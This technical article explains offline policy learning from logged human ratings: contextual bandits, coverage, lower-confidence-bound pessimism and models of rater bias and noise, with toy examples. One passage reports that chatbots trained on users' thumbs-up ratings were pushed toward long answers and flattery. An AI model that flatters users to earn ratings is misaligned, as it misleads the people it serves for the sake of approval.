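# Offline policy learning from human ratings: rating models, reward noise and when ratings can be used directly

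## Learning a policy from a fixed set of human ratings

Offline policy learning from human ratings trains a system on scores that people have already given to its outputs. For example, a translation service might collect star ratings from its customers, or a chatbot might collect thumbs up and thumbs down. The operator stores each score with the input and the rated output, and later trains a new version of the system on those records without collecting more ratings. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. "Offline" means the system cannot try an action to see what happens.

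Logging users' scores and training on them later is safer than updating a live system on every score. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, point out that some user feedback is hostile or misleading, so a system that updated itself this way could quickly get worse.

The operator can treat each logged score as a measurement of how good the output was and train on it directly, or fit a model that predicts scores and train on the predictions. An operator who thinks people are poor at giving absolute scores can instead ask them which of two outputs is better. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied the choice between ratings and comparisons mathematically. They asked whether a method finds the best policy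 under a given assumption about how people judge, and how much data it needs.

### The contextual bandit

The simplest setting for that question is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". A gambler who plays one machine learns what it pays out, but not what the others would have paid. "Contextual" means that the situation changes from one round to the next.

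In each round, a context $s$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and the system picks an action $a$. The pair has a true reward $r(s,a)$, a number between 0 and some maximum $R$, which nobody observes. The action has no influence on the next context. For a chatbot, the context is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods for training language models on human judgements make the same simplification by treating prompts as independent of one another.

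A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each context. Its value in a context is the true reward it earns there on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, always takes the action with the highest true reward. The suboptimality of any other policy is the amount by which it falls short, averaged over contexts:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi)=\sum_s \rho(s)\,\Bigl(\max_a r(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)\Bigr).$$

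Suboptimality is defined by true reward, not ratings, so a policy with excellent ratings can still have high suboptimality. Nobody can measure it in real-world use, where the true reward is unknown. To deal with this, theorists assume a model of the rater, while experimenters use a stand-in for the true reward, such as a game's own score or a professional's reference translation.

### One prompt, three replies

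Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Reply A explains the scattering of sunlight in plain words, reply B explains it with equations, and reply C claims that the sky reflects the sea. Their true rewards are 4.2, 3.4 and 1.2 out of 5.

A rating record is a triple $(s,a,\tilde r)$ of a prompt $s$, one reply $a$, and the score $\tilde r$ a person gave that reply. Nine such records might look like this.

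| Reply | True reward (hidden) | Ratings in the log | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.4 | 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 |
| C | 1.2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |

We can learn a policy by hand by averaging each reply's ratings and always giving the reply with the highest average, which is A. The suboptimality is zero even though all three averages are slightly off, because the policy only requires the best reply to have the highest average. Copying the old system would have done much worse. If it gave the replies as often as they appear in the log (four, three and two times in nine), its value was about 3.27 and its suboptimality about 0.93.

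This method can easily fail when an action has few ratings. If the log held only one rating of C, a 5 given as a joke, C would have the highest average. The learned policy would then always choose C, the answer that the sky reflects the sea, with a suboptimality of 3.0. An offline learner cannot collect more ratings to correct the error, so the theory emphasizes pessimism (marking down actions with few ratings) and coverage (how well the log represents the good actions).

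A comparison record $(s,a^0,a^1,y)$ contains the prompt, two replies, and a label for the reply the person preferred. Suppose people chose A over B in three of four comparisons, and B over C in three of four. These choices rank A first, but turning them into numerical rewards requires an assumption, usually the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of choosing one reply over another equal the difference between their rewards. Odds of three to one then mean a gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ between A and B, and the same gap between B and C. The gaps add, so people should choose A over C nine times in ten, even though nobody compared those two replies.

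The rewards 2.2, 1.1 and 0 fit these eight choices, but so do 102.2, 101.1 and 100. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only differences in reward. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether all three replies are excellent or all three are bad. This doesn't matter when choosing among replies to one prompt.

Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common recipe that pairs the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. There is no recipe for converting comparisons back into ratings. A rating is a number given to a single reply. Comparison forms may also use numbers, such as a scale from 1 for "A is much better" to 5 for "B is much better", but each of those numbers describes a pair of replies.

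### Three uses of human judgement

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tests all three uses on machine translation. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

Direct use of ratings means that every number the training procedure treats as a reward is a rating that a person gave to that action in that context. Averaging the table above is direct use. When the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, there is no table to average, and Kreutzer and colleagues instead adjusted $\theta$ to maximise

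$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for a logged translation divided by the total for all logged translations in the same training batch. The translations in a batch compete for probability, and the highly rated ones gain it. A translation outside the log gets no reward at all. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, likewise train a language model on triples of prompt, reply and score with no reward model in between, and they describe their setting as offline reinforcement learning in the contextual bandit case.

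A reward model fitted to ratings is a function $f$ that takes a context and an action and predicts the score. The usual fit minimises the squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(s_i,a_i)-\tilde r_i\bigr)^2,$$

and the policy then trains on the predictions of $f$.

A reward model learned from comparisons is the same kind of function, but it is fitted to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses squared error for ratings and cross-entropy for comparisons. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the choice the person made. The policy can then train on either model in the same way.

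Direct use and a reward model fitted to ratings sound like rival methods, but for a finite table of actions they are the same method. Let $f$ have one free entry for each pair $(s,a)$. The squared error then splits into separate sums, one per entry, and each entry can be set without regard to the others. Setting the derivative of one sum to zero gives

$$\sum_{i:\,(s_i,a_i)=(s,a)}\bigl(f(s,a)-\tilde r_i\bigr)=0,$$

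so the best entry is the average of that action's ratings. For reply A, the value 4.0 leaves a total squared error of 2, while 4.5 would leave 3. Anyone who averages ratings in a table has already fitted the least-squares reward model.

A separate model is therefore worth using only if it can do something the average cannot, such as generalise across actions. A table of ratings is impractical for language because there are too many possible outputs. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence estimate that a translation system that chooses from 30,000 tokens (word pieces) and produces outputs 100 tokens long has $30{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs. Most outputs will have no ratings, and almost none will have two. A model that has learned what good translations have in common can use a rating for one sentence when it scores another.

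A reward model can also correct for differences in how strictly people rate. Suppose a strict rater gives A a 3 and C a 1, while a lenient rater gives B a 4 and C a 3. B has the highest average, but the strict rater placed A two points above C, while the lenient one placed B only one point above C. A model with a separate offset for each person therefore ranks A first. The 2018 translation study used a simpler correction, rescaling each student's ratings to the same mean and spread before averaging them. It used the rescaled ratings for direct training as well as for the reward model, so the correction can be made without a second network, though it still needs a simple model of each rater.

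A reward model can also score new outputs. In much reinforcement learning, the policy produces new actions throughout training, and each needs a reward immediately. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems to play video games and control simulated robots. Such tasks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person reward all of it. Ratings are also scarce in deployed products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. A model fitted to those reactions can score every message, including those from a version of the chatbot that no user has tried. However, training then treats the model's errors as if they were human judgements.

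### What "statistically sound" means here

Whether direct use is sound comes down to three demands.

The suboptimality of the learned policy must go to zero as the number of ratings grows. More ratings average out random errors, but not errors that raters share. If raters find the tale about the sea so charming that reply C averages 4.4 in the long run and A only 4.1, a million ratings will only make the learner more likely to choose C, the wrong reply.

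The error also has to fall fast enough to be useful. In many statistical problems it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as much data. If it shrinks like $1/n^{1/4}$, the same improvement takes ten thousand times as much. A method with the slower rate is still right in the limit, but it needs too much data to be practical.

Last, there have to be confidence bounds that hold at the sample size one actually has. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contains a bound of this type for a single context, a set of $|\mathcal A|$ actions and observed rewards between 0 and 1. A suitably pessimistic learner picks an action $\hat a$ for which, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

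$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, $\delta$ is a user-chosen parameter that sets the allowed chance of failure, and $C^*$ measures coverage, with $C^*=2$ when the best action makes up half of the data. For three replies, $C^*=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that the chosen reply is within about 0.20 of the best given 1,000 ratings, and within about 0.10 given 4,000. The theorem also requires at least $8C^*\log(1/\delta)$ ratings, which is 48 here, so it doesn't apply to the example with nine ratings.

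The bound assumes that the observed rewards average to the true reward. A 1-to-5 rating can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but whether it averages to the true reward depends on how people rate and can't be established by mathematics alone.

### Cheap ratings, popular comparisons

Ratings are attractive mainly because they are cheap to collect. A user of a chatbot or translation service sees one output and can rate it with a tap, but is unlikely to compare several alternatives. Richemond and colleagues observe that paired judgements generally come from paid raters, while users produce single judgements at a much larger scale. They add that choosing within a pair gets harder as models improve and both replies are good. *KTO* (2024), which introduced another method for training on thumbs up and down, started from a similar premise, that the volume of ratings might compensate even if each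 one carries less information than a comparison.

Language-model developers, however, mostly train on rankings of replies and keep ratings, if at all, as extra information, according to Lambert's textbook, whose text runs into 2026. One reason is that Christiano and colleagues observed in their own labelling work that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also ran a controlled test of scores against comparisons, but the scores came from each task's built-in reward function rather than from people. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, and neither was consistently better on the Atari games. These results are evidence about fitting a network to numbers on an uneven scale, but they don't show how well people rate.

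Other reasons for using comparisons have little to do with raters. Meta chose them for its *Llama 2* chat models (2023) mainly because they let it collect more diverse prompts, and it gathered over a million comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the continued use of comparisons to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice.

Although convenient, pairwise comparisons don't record how much better one reply is than another. If one reply corrects a dangerous medical error and another only tidies up the spelling, each counts as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only these wins can always pick the best available model. A policy stored as a small table avoids this problem because it can choose the best reply to each prompt separately. A language model uses the same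 weights for every prompt, so improving its reply to one prompt can worsen its reply to another, and the size of each improvement then matters.

Developers still use thumbs ratings, but with some suspicion. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in production, reports that reward models fitted to users' thumbs up largely agreed with the developers' comparison-based model but failed as a training target. Users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave one when it said a warm goodbye, so the fitted models favoured long answers over questions and encouraged flattery. The developers now use these models only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies.

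## What the data must cover, and why the learner should be cautious

In the blue-sky example, a single joke rating was enough to make reply C win. Real logs contain many replies that could win this way, because a deployed system gives a few replies repeatedly and a great many others only once.

### How an action seen once can win

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives an example with one context. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its true reward is 0.25. If one of these other actions appears in the log only once, there is a 1/4 chance that its average is 1, which beats the best action's 0.5. If ten of them appear once each, the chance that at least one has an average of 1 is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. When that happens, the learner picks an action whose true reward is half the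 best action's. More ratings of the best action can't help, because its average is already exact.

The paper also proves a general version, in which the best action makes up about 91% of the log and the learner still fails almost every time. For a log of $n$ records, the proof uses a problem with $n^3$ actions, so a log of 500 records means 125 million actions. About 455 of the records contain the best action, and the other 45 or so almost certainly contain 45 different actions. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.80, and each other action gives 0.84 or 0 with equal probability, for a true reward of 0.42. If any of the 45 other actions gave 0.84 in the log, the learner picks one of those, and its true reward is 0.38 lower than the best action's. The learner avoids this only if all 45 gave 0, which has a chance of about one in 35 trillion.

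The number of actions in this proof grows with the size of the log. In a fixed problem with three replies, every reply that keeps appearing would eventually collect enough ratings for averaging to pick the best of them. So the theorem rules out any guarantee for averaging that depends only on how often the log contains the best action, but it doesn't show that averaging always fails. The result is relevant to language because the number of possible replies is vast.

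### What the log has to contain

Let $d(s,a)$ be the probability that a record in the log has context $s$ and action $a$. Full coverage means $d(s,a)>0$ for every context and every action. Single-policy coverage is weaker because it requires $d(s,a)>0$ only for the actions that one policy takes, usually the best policy. The log may then lack any number of bad actions.

Both conditions are yes-or-no, and an action that makes up a billionth of the log would satisfy them. The concentrability coefficient measures how good the coverage is. In a contextual bandit it is

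$$C^*=\max_s\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s,\pi^*(s))},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the share of future requests with context $s$, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action there. Here is the calculation for a log with two prompts, one about the colour of the sky and one about boiling an egg.

| Prompt | Share of requests | Reply | Share of the log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | A (best) | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Sky | 0.60 | B | 0.28 | 2.1 |
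| Sky | 0.60 | C | 0.02 | 30.0 |
| Egg | 0.40 | D (best) | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Egg | 0.40 | E | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The best policy gives replies A and D, whose ratios are 2 and 4, so $C^*=4$. The full-coverage coefficient has to allow for a policy that gives any of the five replies, and it is 30 because of reply C. If C had never appeared in the log, the full-coverage coefficient would be infinite and $C^*$ would still be 4. If D had never appeared, $C^*$ would be infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

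The smallest possible value of $C^*$ is 1, which occurs when the log contains only the best actions and its prompts appear in the same proportions as in future requests. With a single context, $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the log, so $n/C^*$ is the expected number of ratings for the best action. For example, if $C^*=4$, about 250 of a thousand ratings are for the best action. An operator can't compute $C^*$ from a real log, because that requires knowing which replies are best.

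Full coverage is hard to achieve, as Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* using the game of Go. Almost every position can be reached by some policy, so the data would have to include almost all positions. Collecting data evenly over all positions would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient, and with it the amount of data needed, would grow with the number of positions. Che therefore recommends assuming only single-policy coverage. In tasks with many steps, even that may not be enough, depending on what the learner's model can represent.

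A learner that generalises across actions can manage with less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that when the quantity to be learned is linear in known features, the log only has to cover the features of good actions, and the actions themselves may be missing. Suppose a reply earns one amount for being correct and another for being plainly worded, and its reward is the sum. Half of the log consists of replies that are correct but technical, and half of replies that are plain but wrong. No reply in the log is both correct and plain, so the ratio for such a reply is infinite. The learner can still estimate the two amounts separately and add them. For this case Jiang and Xie give the coefficient

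$$\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of the good reply's features and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log. With $\phi=(1,1)$ and the two halves of the log at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it equals 4. This is the statistical case for fitting a reward model, and it depends on the rewards really adding up in this way. If plain wording only has value in a correct reply, the log contains no evidence of that.

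### The lower confidence bound rule

Single-policy coverage is enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning it scores each action by a low estimate of its reward. The standard method is the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which has four steps.

1. Count the ratings $m$ of each action in each context.
2. Average them to get $\hat r(s,a)$.
3. Subtract the penalty
$$b(s,a)=c\sqrt{\frac{V\log(SA/\delta)}{m}}.$$
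4. In each context, choose the action with the largest $\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)$.

Ji and colleagues use a penalty of this form. $V$ is an upper bound on the variance of a single rating, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of contexts and actions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $c$ is a constant. The penalty halves when an action has four times as many ratings. It grows with the number of actions, because more estimates mean more chances for one of them to be badly wrong, but the growth is only logarithmic.

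For ratings between 0 and 1, the penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent ratings have the true reward $r$ as their mean, then

$$P\bigl(|\hat r-r|\ge t\bigr)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta/(SA)$ and solving for $t$ gives $t=\sqrt{\log(2SA/\delta)/(2m)}$. Each of the $SA$ estimates is then off by more than its penalty with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, so the probability that any of them is off by more than its penalty is at most $\delta$. Apart from the extra 2 inside the logarithm, this is the general penalty with $c=\sqrt2$ and $V=1/4$, the largest variance a number between 0 and 1 can have.

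We can apply this to the three replies about the sky, where reply C's only rating is the joke. For the table, we rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and use $\delta=0.05$.

| Reply | Ratings | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | 0.58 | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.55 | −0.55 |

Reply C has the highest average rating, but the rule chooses A. A's margin means little with only eight ratings, because all three lower bounds are below zero and rewards are already known to be at least zero. Ji and colleagues' version of the rule replaces negative bounds with zero, which would make the three replies tie.

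With more data, the rule picks the best action. In the problem with 125 million actions and $\delta=1/500$, the best action has 455 records and a penalty of 0.17, so its lower bound is 0.63. An action with a single record and a reward of 0.84 has a penalty of 3.57, so its lower bound is −2.73. An action that never appears in the data gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its lower bound of −1 is also below 0.63.

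### Why the loss is at most twice one penalty

The guarantee for this rule has a very short proof. Take one context, and suppose that every average is within its penalty of the true reward:

$$|\hat r(a)-r(a)|\le b(a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the action that the rule chooses. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
r(a^*)&\le \hat r(a^*)+b(a^*)\\
&=\bigl[\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\bigr]+2b(a^*)\\
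&\le \bigl[\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\bigr]+2b(a^*)\\
&\le r(\hat a)+2b(a^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines use the assumption. The third holds because $\hat a$ has the largest lower bound. So the loss $r(a^*)-r(\hat a)$ is at most $2b(a^*)$, twice the penalty of the best action.

The penalty of the chosen action no longer appears in the bound. By the same reasoning, a learner that picks the action with the highest average rating has a loss of at most $b(a^*)+b(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ may well be an action with one rating and a very large penalty. As Jiang and Xie note, the loss of a learner that relies on averages depends on the worst estimation error among all actions, while the loss of the LCB rule depends only on its uncertainty about the best action.

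The proof works for any action $a$, not just the best action $a^*$, so the rule does at most $2b(a)$ worse than $a$. If the best reply has two ratings and the second-best has a thousand, the learner may miss the best reply, but it will do nearly as well as the second-best or better.

The size of $b(a^*)$ depends on how many ratings the best action has, which is at least $n/C^*$ in expectation. If $n\ge 8C^*\log(1/\delta)$, it has at least half that many with probability at least $1-\delta$. Substituting $m=n/(2C^*)$ into the Hoeffding penalty then gives $2b(a^*)\le 2\sqrt{C^*\log(2A/\delta)/n}$, the bound already quoted for a single context. The loss therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under single-policy coverage, and doubling $C^*$ doubles the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy.

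With several contexts, the rule runs separately in each one, and the suboptimality is at most the average of $2b(s,\pi^*(s))$ over contexts. The ratings now have to be shared among $S$ problems, which puts a factor of $S$ under the square root. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves a sharper bound for two or more contexts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

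$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{n}}+\frac{S}{n}.$$

The second term accounts for contexts where the best action may never appear in the log. When $C^*=1$, only this term remains, and the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

### When copying works better

With one context and $C^*\ge2$, no method can improve on the LCB rule's worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Two actions are enough to show why. Suppose one makes up a fraction $1/C^*$ of the log and is either slightly better or slightly worse than the other. Only about $n/C^*$ ratings help determine whether it is better or worse, which is too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than $\sqrt{C^*/n}$.

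When $C^*<2$, the best action is expected to make up more than half of the log, so an operator who knows this can ignore the ratings and choose the most frequent action. This fails only if the best action makes up half of the records or fewer. If its expected share is 60%, the chance of that in 1,000 records is less than two in a billion. For the same log, with three actions and $\delta=0.05$, LCB guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.18.

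Without a penalty, the rule picks the action with the highest average rating. A larger penalty moves it closer to copying, and a very large one outweighs the differences in ratings, so the rule picks the most frequent action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that with one context, no single penalty setting is best both above and below $C^*=2$. With two or more contexts, a single setting is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every $C^*$, so the operator doesn't need to know $C^*$ to use the rule.

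Copying the old system is risky when nobody knows whether it usually gave the best reply. If it gave a mediocre reply 60% of the time, a learner that copies it will keep giving that reply, however low its ratings are.

### Caution in large models

Researchers now treat pessimism as the standard answer to poor coverage, and Jiang and Xie organise much of their survey around it. Steier, an independent researcher, calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning, because a large coverage coefficient raises the amount of data needed even when the problem is otherwise simple. Steier advises operators whose logs cover too little to estimate a range for a new policy's value and hold off deploying it until they have more data.

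The LCB rule is harder to apply to a neural network. A network has no count $m$ for a reply that nobody has rated, so the penalty has to come from another measure of uncertainty. Linear models have a formula for this. Jiang and Xie describe a common workaround for networks, which is to treat the last layer's outputs as the features of a linear model and apply that formula. The proof then no longer holds, because the network learned those features from the data.

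Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from the one that produced the data, usually through the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Language model training uses a similar penalty for departing from a reference policy, the model that training started from. Jiang and Xie consider the logarithm a very weak restraint. If the reference policy gives a reply a probability of one in a million, moving all of the probability to that reply adds a penalty of $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ before weighting. The statistical uncertainty about the reply's reward grows with the square root of the ratio, $\sqrt{10^6}=1{,}000$. If the reward model badly overrates the reply, the excess reward can easily exceed the penalty. They cite recent work on language models in which this kind of penalty alone failed to keep the policy close to its data.

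A learner can be cautious in more than one way. Suppose the data show that reply X is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and reply Y between 0.3 and 0.9. The LCB rule picks X, which has the better worst case. But if X is worth 0.4 and Y 0.9, an operator who picks X misses out on 0.5. An operator who wants to limit that possible loss would pick Y, which could miss out on at most 0.3. Jiang and Xie regard the choice between these goals as a matter of preference. They also describe maximising the worst-case improvement over an existing policy, which ensures that the new policy is no worse, provided that the truth lies within the range the learner considered. That may suit an operator who already has a working system.

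### The penalty has to fit the noise

These guarantees depend on the penalties being valid confidence widths for the ratings people gave. Ji and colleagues state the standard guarantee for rewards that the learner observes exactly or with additive sub-Gaussian noise. Extreme values of such noise are no more frequent than those of some normal distribution. Human ratings can violate these assumptions in several ways.

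The penalty shrinks as ratings accumulate, even when raters share an error. In the three-reply example, it falls below 0.1 once a reply has 240 ratings. If raters overrate reply C by 0.1, its lower bound will usually be above its true reward after that point. Repeated ratings from one person cause a similar problem. The formula counts a hundred scores from the same lenient user as a hundred independent observations, but the leniency doesn't average out.

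An error in $V$ can also do a lot of damage, because the rule picks the action with the highest bound. Suppose the noise is normal and the penalty is wide enough that each action has a one-in-a-million chance of a bound above its true reward. Among a million actions, we expect one such mistake. If the operator's figure for $V$ is four times too small, every penalty is half the correct width, and about 8,700 actions will have bounds that are too high. The highest bound may well be one of these. Ji and colleagues prove that even the right variance may not be enough when the noise has heavier tails.

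## What a human rating measures

A confidence bound limits how far an action's average rating can be from the average it would reach with unlimited ratings. It does not establish whether the action with the highest long-run average is also the best action. To determine that, researchers assume a rating model, which is a formula for the score a person gives to an action with a given true reward.

### True value, bias and noise

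The simplest rating model comes from research on video quality, where panels of about 24 people score clips on a five-point scale. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, wrote the score that rater $i$ gives to clip $j$ as

$$o_{ij}=\psi_j+\Delta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the clip's true quality, $\Delta_i$ is the rater's bias, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that averages to zero. The bias is constant for each rater, so a strict person is equally strict about every clip. A rater's estimated bias is the average gap between their scores and the panel's averages. In nine datasets it was typically between −0.6 and 0.6 points, although one rater scored 1.18 points below the rest of the panel.

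In a follow-up, Janowski and Pinson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, split the noise in two. In the notation of Janowski, Nawała and colleagues (2019), in *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis*, the model becomes

$$U_{ij}=\psi_j+\Delta_i+\upsilon_i X+\phi_j Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables, $\upsilon_i$ is the rater's imprecision and $\phi_j$ is the difficulty of scoring the clip. When people scored the same clips again, none of them exactly repeated their earlier scores. The random part of a person's scores covered about half of the scale.

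Noise of that size averages out if there are enough ratings. The biases don't affect comparisons between clips when everyone rates every clip, because each clip's average contains the same biases. Subtracting them leaves the averages unchanged but reduces the spread of the scores. When Janowski and Pinson did this for six of their datasets, 2.69% of the pairs of clips became statistically distinguishable, 0.08% became indistinguishable, and no pair changed order.

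Ji and colleagues carry this model over to the contextual bandit, but they consider a single rater and attach the bias to the context and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\varepsilon.$$

This is a much more pessimistic assumption, because the rater can now be generous to one reply and harsh to another. Suppose replies A and C both have a long-run average rating of 4.0. A could be worth 4.5 and C 3.5, with biases of −0.5 and 0.5, or the values and biases could be swapped. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them which reply is better. A learner that picks A with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $1-p$ in the first case and $p$ in the second, so its expected loss is at least 0.5 in one of them.

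The learner can do better if the bias has a known limit. If no bias is larger than $B$ in either direction, and $\hat a$ is the action with the highest long-run average $\mu$, then

$$r(a^*)\le\mu(a^*)+B\le\mu(\hat a)+B\le r(\hat a)+2B.$$

With biases of up to half a point, the loss is therefore at most one point. However, the learner is only certain to find the best action if that action leads by more than one point. In the blue-sky example, reply A leads B by 0.8, so the learner isn't certain to choose A.

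### A bias that keeps the order

Ji and colleagues think this model is unrealistic, because a biased person should still be able to recognise the best action on average. They propose

$$\tilde r(s,a)=h\bigl(r(s,a),\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise and $h$ is a fixed function that the learner doesn't know. Averaging over the noise gives $\bar h(r)$, the long-run average rating of an action with true reward $r$. The model comes with three conditions.

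The first condition makes $\bar h$ strictly increasing, so an action with a higher true reward always has a higher average rating. Average ratings must also stay within the range of the true rewards, and an action with a true reward of zero must have an average rating of zero. This last condition only rules out adding a constant to every rating.

The second condition is that the noise must be symmetric around the average and a polynomial in $\varepsilon$. Its size may depend on the reward, so people could, for example, rate good replies more erratically than bad ones.

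The third condition limits how much the bias can distort gaps. For rewards $r_1\ge r_2$, there must be a constant $C$ with

$$\bar h(r_1)-\bar h(r_2)\le C\,\bar h(r_1-r_2),$$

and the inverse of $\bar h$ must satisfy an inequality of the same form. In plain words, a gap anywhere on the scale can't grow out of proportion to an equal gap that starts at zero.

Their example is $\bar h(r)=r^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Replies worth 0.9 and 0.8 then get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, while replies worth 0.2 and 0.1 get 0.04 and 0.01. A reward gap of 0.1 becomes a rating gap of 0.17 near the top and 0.03 near the bottom. They justify the formula by describing opinionated raters who mark poor work down and good work up, but $r^2$ is never above $r$ on this range, so no average rating is higher than the reward.

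The example also fails half of the third condition, although the paper says it meets all three. For rewards of 1 and $1-t$, the average ratings differ by $2t-t^2$, while $\bar h(t)=t^2$, so the ratio is $2/t-1$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0. The other half, which turns a small gap between average ratings into a limit on the gap between true rewards, holds because $\sqrt{r_1}-\sqrt{r_2}\le\sqrt{r_1-r_2}$.

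The model also makes a stronger assumption, that the function $h$ depends on the action only through its true reward. Two equally good replies must therefore get the same average rating, whatever their length or tone. If people give longer replies higher ratings just for being longer, the model is wrong.

Symmetric noise is also a poor model of star ratings. Someone may well give 3 stars to a reply that averages 4.8, but nobody can give it 6.6, which is just as far above the average. Janowski and Pinson found that scores varied most in the middle of the scale and least at both ends, whereas the noise in the $r^2$ example keeps growing with the reward.

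### From an impression to a number of stars

Threshold models account for the limits of the scale. The rater forms a private impression $z=r+\varepsilon$, and the score depends on where $z$ falls among four cutpoints $\tau_1<\tau_2<\tau_3<\tau_4$. The rater gives one star if $z$ is below $\tau_1$, two if it is between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on up to five. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating needs only one cutpoint.

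The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, so going from four stars to five may take a much larger improvement than going from three to four. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that we could relabel the five levels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, because only their order means anything. But averages depend on the labels. Suppose one reply gets two 3s and another gets a 1 and a 4. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. With the new labels, the averages are 7 and 8.5, so the second reply has the higher average.

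This may look fatal for averaging, but it's less serious when there are many ratings. The long-run average score is

$$\mathbb E[\text{score}]=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}P(z>\tau_k).$$

If the noise has the same distribution for every reply, each term increases with $r$, and so does the sum. Uneven cutpoints alone therefore do not change the order of the replies.

Average star ratings can rank two replies differently from average impressions when people disagree more about one reply than the other. Suppose the cutpoints between stars are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the noise is normal. Reply P has an average impression of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2, because some people love it and others find it useless. Reply Q has an average impression of 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. P then averages 4.02 stars and Q averages 4.38. P averages fewer stars because the people who love it can't give it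 more than five, while the people who dislike it can rate it much lower.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrate reversals like this one and find that averaging several such measurements doesn't remove them. They recommend a threshold model instead. Researchers still dispute whether averages are acceptable for questionnaires that combine many items. But according to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that answers to a single item shouldn't be analysed as evenly spaced numbers, and a star rating of one reply is a single item.

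An operator might still prefer Q, since it disappoints fewer people. The threshold model ranks P first only because it treats the average impression as the true reward, and no amount of rating data can establish whether the average is the right thing to maximise.

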